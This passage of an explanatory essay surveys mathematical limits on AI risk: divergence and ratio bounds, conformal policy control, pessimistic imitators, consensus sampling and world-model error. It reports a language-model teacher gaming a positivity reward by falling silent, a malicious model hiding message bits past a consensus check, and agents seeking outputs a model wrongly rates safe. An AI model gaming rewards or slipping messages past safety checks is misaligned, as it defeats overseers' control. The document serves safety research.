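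Language-model developers already limit divergence during training by penalising a model for moving too far from an earlier version while rewarding it for good replies. Recent methods guarantee an explicit limit. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs a powerful model with a weaker one trained only on openly licensed text, to stop the powerful model from reciting copyrighted books. At each token (a word or part of one), it mixes the two models' probabilities to stay as close as possible to the powerful model without exceeding a budget for divergence from the weaker one. The token budgets add up to a limit for the whole text, and any unused budget carries over to later tokens.

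Across six pairs of models, this closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the powerful model and the safe one, and kept the text nearly as fluent and factual as the powerful model's. He and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds with the logarithm of the largest ratio in place of the average, which is the version that designers worried about rare disasters would need.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing how large the ratio may safely be. The method starts with a policy whose harm is already acceptable and a newer policy trained to perform better. Wherever the newer policy is more than β times as likely as the safe one to take an action, the method cuts that action's probability to β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. To choose β, it takes records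 of what happened under the safe policy and weights each by how much more likely the new policy makes that action. It starts with a small β and raises it until the estimated harm, including an allowance for the worst possible next case, would exceed the user's limit. Expected harm is then at most the limit plus a small term that depends on how much β would change if one record changed.

As Prinster and colleagues point out, the agent doesn't need to know how the world will respond, because only its own choice of actions has changed. In one test, a language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecule-design task. Without the limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the task's rules. With a moderate limit, the model broke them less often and found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

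The guarantee is an average over all the situations the agent meets, so the risk in any one of them can still be high, and it assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. It also requires a record of the harm that followed each action. This is possible for a false medical claim, which a doctor can check the same day, but not for harm that appears in fifty years. The plain ratio bound needs no such records, but designers then have to judge for themselves how much harm the baseline does.

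All these methods depend on the trusted model being trustworthy. Developers usually have only a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can stay close to such a model and still act unlike people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator assigns some probability to actions that people would never take, because its training data doesn't rule them out. An agent that seeks reward can then choose those actions while diverging little from the imitator.

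Cohen and colleagues tested this with a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total divergence from the original model to 20 for the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and the scoring program rated silence as neutral, and so better than a complaint. Falling silent used much of the allowed divergence at the start, but staying silent then added very little. Even with a limit of 10, the teacher often fell silent. Cohen and colleagues calculate that this limit would be consistent with the behavior of real teachers only if about one conversation in 22,000 went this way, which they find implausible. When another model compared transcripts, it rated the original teacher better than the one with a limit of 20 about 89% of the time.

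They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. If one of the models is correct, no action gets more probability than the real person would give it, so a ratio bound relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model.

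*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a similar idea for when developers have several models and don't know which are safe. Suppose two of three models are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws a reply from it, and checks the probability each model gives that reply. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest figures divided by the average of all three. If a malicious model gives a reply a probability of 0.5 and the others give it 0.001 and 0.002, the algorithm accepts it only 0.9% of the time. After rejecting R replies, it declines to answer.

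In each attempt, the chance of drawing and accepting a given reply equals the average of the two lowest probabilities that the models give it, which can't exceed the average for the two safe models. Over R attempts, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safe models, whichever replies are harmful. By the same argument, a malicious model can hide a message of at most log₂(R + 1) bits in a reply. Even harmless models often give very different probabilities to the same text, so the algorithm may return no answer most of the time. Kalai and colleagues also state that the bound applies to one prompt at a time and doesn't cover harms to society or harms that build up over several interactions. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up, describes an attempt to identify the models that are unsafe for a given task and exclude them from the decision.

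Other limits sound similar but guarantee less. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if extreme errors in the reward are common enough, a model can earn an enormous reward within a divergence limit and still be no more useful than the model it started from. The reward models they tested did not seem to have such errors. Developers can also limit how far training moves a model's weights. This bounds the change in its rate of unsafe replies only if that rate varies smoothly with the weights, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) did not measure how smoothly it varies. The paper calls such a limit "not a safety certificate" because it restricts improvement as much as deterioration.

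### What the limits require

A ratio bound limits harm only relative to the baseline. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where designers would get a trusted distribution and how they would choose an acceptable level of risk. Choosing from the top 1% instead of the top 10% seems to improve performance, and narrowing the choice further might too, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Even for replies written by pharmacists, showing with 95% confidence that they do harm at most once in a billion would take about three billion harmless replies, and the count would miss harm in the far future. The best argument for a human baseline is that people have always given one another advice, so the world already bears the risk of typical human replies. However, people have much less experience with a single adviser that gives billions of replies a day.

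The derivations also assume that w(m) and h(m) are the same whoever wrote the reply. This assumption fails if people trust the assistant more than a pharmacist, or if its answer arrives in a second instead of after a long wait on the phone. Designers can avoid this problem by using a baseline in which the same system, with the same name and delay, sends a person's reply instead of the model's. The bound then covers only the choice of reply, not the effects of the system's existence, such as the electricity it uses or the studying that people no longer do because they can ask it. Developers would have to estimate those effects separately.

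The stakes must also be limited, because a given total variation distance permits a larger expected loss when more lives are at stake. The ratio bound does not require limited stakes, but it only limits expected harm to a multiple of the baseline's. For someone who counts every future person, even a pharmacist's reply may carry an expected harm so large or uncertain that a limit of 100 times that harm is not useful.

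The limits apply to benefits as well as harms. If one human reply in a trillion contains a cure for a disease, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% produces the cure at most once in ten billion replies. Designers who want an AI to do things people almost never do will have to accept a large c or find another form of protection.

### The gap between the model and the world

A world model can justify outputs that no person would give, but it introduces an error of its own. For the same output, let η be the total variation distance between the model's predictions and the world's, over the variables and the period that the safety specification covers. Harm, as the specification defines it, is one event, and no event's probability differs by more than η, so

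P(harm in the world) ≤ P(harm in the model) + η.

If a proof limits the probability of harm in the model to one in a billion and η is 0.01, the real risk could still be slightly above 1%, and improving the proof wouldn't change that. If the specification never mentions the woman's brother, he is unprotected even if the model is perfect (η = 0).

η can be estimated with the calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues, in which a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. This gives an upper bound of 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than nε. *RECREG* (2026) checks a learning agent's actions against a learned model of its surroundings and uses a closely related result to limit the error in the predicted chance of reaching an unsafe state.

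Chaos affects η differently depending on what the specification measures. Suppose the world follows the doubling map, and the model has the correct rule but omits a disturbance that raises the starting value by a millionth. The model puts the starting value between 0.3 and 0.3 + 2⁻³⁰, an interval about a billionth wide. The true value lies in an interval of the same width, a millionth higher. At each step, someone reads the current value, x, to two decimal places, rounding down.

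| Step | η for that step's reading | η for all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 to 28 | 1 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 30 onwards | 0 | 1 |

For the first 13 steps, the error is too small to affect the readings. After that, the model confidently predicts the wrong readings. From step 30 on, both intervals have spread evenly over the whole range, so the model gives the right odds for any single reading, but it still assigns zero probability to the actual record of readings. For the same reason, a weather model might have a small η for tomorrow's rain and for the average rainfall of a distant decade, but an η near 1 for the exact sequence of storms over the next year.

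The middle of the table looks so bad because the model was too confident. Suppose the start was uncertain by a thousandth, and the model represented that uncertainty correctly except for the same shift of a millionth. Then η would begin at 0.001 and, by the data-processing bound, would never exceed that, even for the complete record. Real models also have errors in their rules, which add up over a history. Suppose the model of the street gives a clear road a 0.1 probability of becoming jammed in each ten-minute step, when the true probability is 0.11. At any single moment, η is at most 0.024. For a complete record of one year, it is about 0.99, because a statistician with the record could almost always tell which rule had produced it.

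The verifier can't establish η, because its proof concerns only the model. The model's developers have to justify η with evidence about the world, and somebody independent should check their figure, since they benefit from a low one. Past predictions can provide evidence, but it takes on the order of ten thousand observations to show that the model's probability for an ordinary yes-or-no outcome is within one percentage point of the true frequency. If developers train the AI to produce outputs that the model rates as safe and useful, the AI will also tend to find outputs that the model wrongly rates as safe. The model may then be badly wrong about the outputs the AI picks, even if it is accurate for typical ones.

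A limit on ratios helps here. Let η(m) be the model's error for reply m. It is never negative, so the ratio bound applies to it just as it does to harm:

P(harm in the world) ≤ P(harm in the model) + c × (average η(m) under the baseline).

If the assistant picks from the best 1% of human replies and the model's average error on human replies is one in 100,000, the error adds at most one in a thousand to the risk of each reply. Developers can then test the model on ordinary human replies instead of anticipating every reply the assistant might find, at least for harms that appear soon enough to be counted.
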